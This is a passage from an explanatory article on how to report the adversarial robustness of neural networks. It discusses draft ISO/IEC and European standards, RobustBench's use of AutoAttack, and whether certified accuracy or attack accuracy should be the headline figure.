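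Other parts of the draft are more useful. Organisations have to document and justify their choice of test data, which makes it harder to pick easy images. When they move a network to other hardware or software, they should check whether changes in the arithmetic, including the order of calculations, affect its robustness. A report that states the numerical precision makes this check easier.

The draft may still change. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it in April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in June.

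European standards bodies are working on a separate standard for accuracy and robustness, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the framework is meant to give high-risk AI systems that follow it a presumption of conformity, meaning that they count as meeting the matching legal requirements. If the final text lets companies report an attack's result without calling it a bound, a weak attack could help a system pass.

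### Which number should lead

*RobustBench* ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack because its developers wanted a standard test that needs a reasonable amount of computation. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, to discourage defences tuned only to AutoAttack. The main advantage of leading with attack accuracy is that it can be measured for networks of any size. Verified accuracy is the alternative, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that the US standards agency NIST attributes the limited use of formal verification to its high cost.

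Papers on verifiers usually report certified accuracy first. Carlini and colleagues prefer provable methods to purely heuristic ones, but they noted in 2019 that the best heuristic defences often had far better *estimated* robustness. Ranking by certified accuracy could place such defences too low.

A third objection concerns the choice of ε. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual setting for ℓ∞ attacks, 8/255, is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's altered images. This is a fair reason to report results at smaller ε as well, but a weaker reason to discount the result at 8/255, because an attacker who knows about the detector can look for adversarial examples that avoid it. If the system includes a detector, the evaluator should attack the classifier and the detector together.

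Where there is room for two numbers, the main result should be the interval from certified accuracy to attack accuracy. If there is room for only one, the choice depends on how it will be used. Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy needs the certified accuracy, because an attack can miss errors. An attack accuracy below a defence's claimed robust accuracy is enough to show that the claim is wrong. A researcher tracking progress on large networks will mostly have to use attack accuracy, and should give the attack's name and the date, since a later attack may lower the figure.
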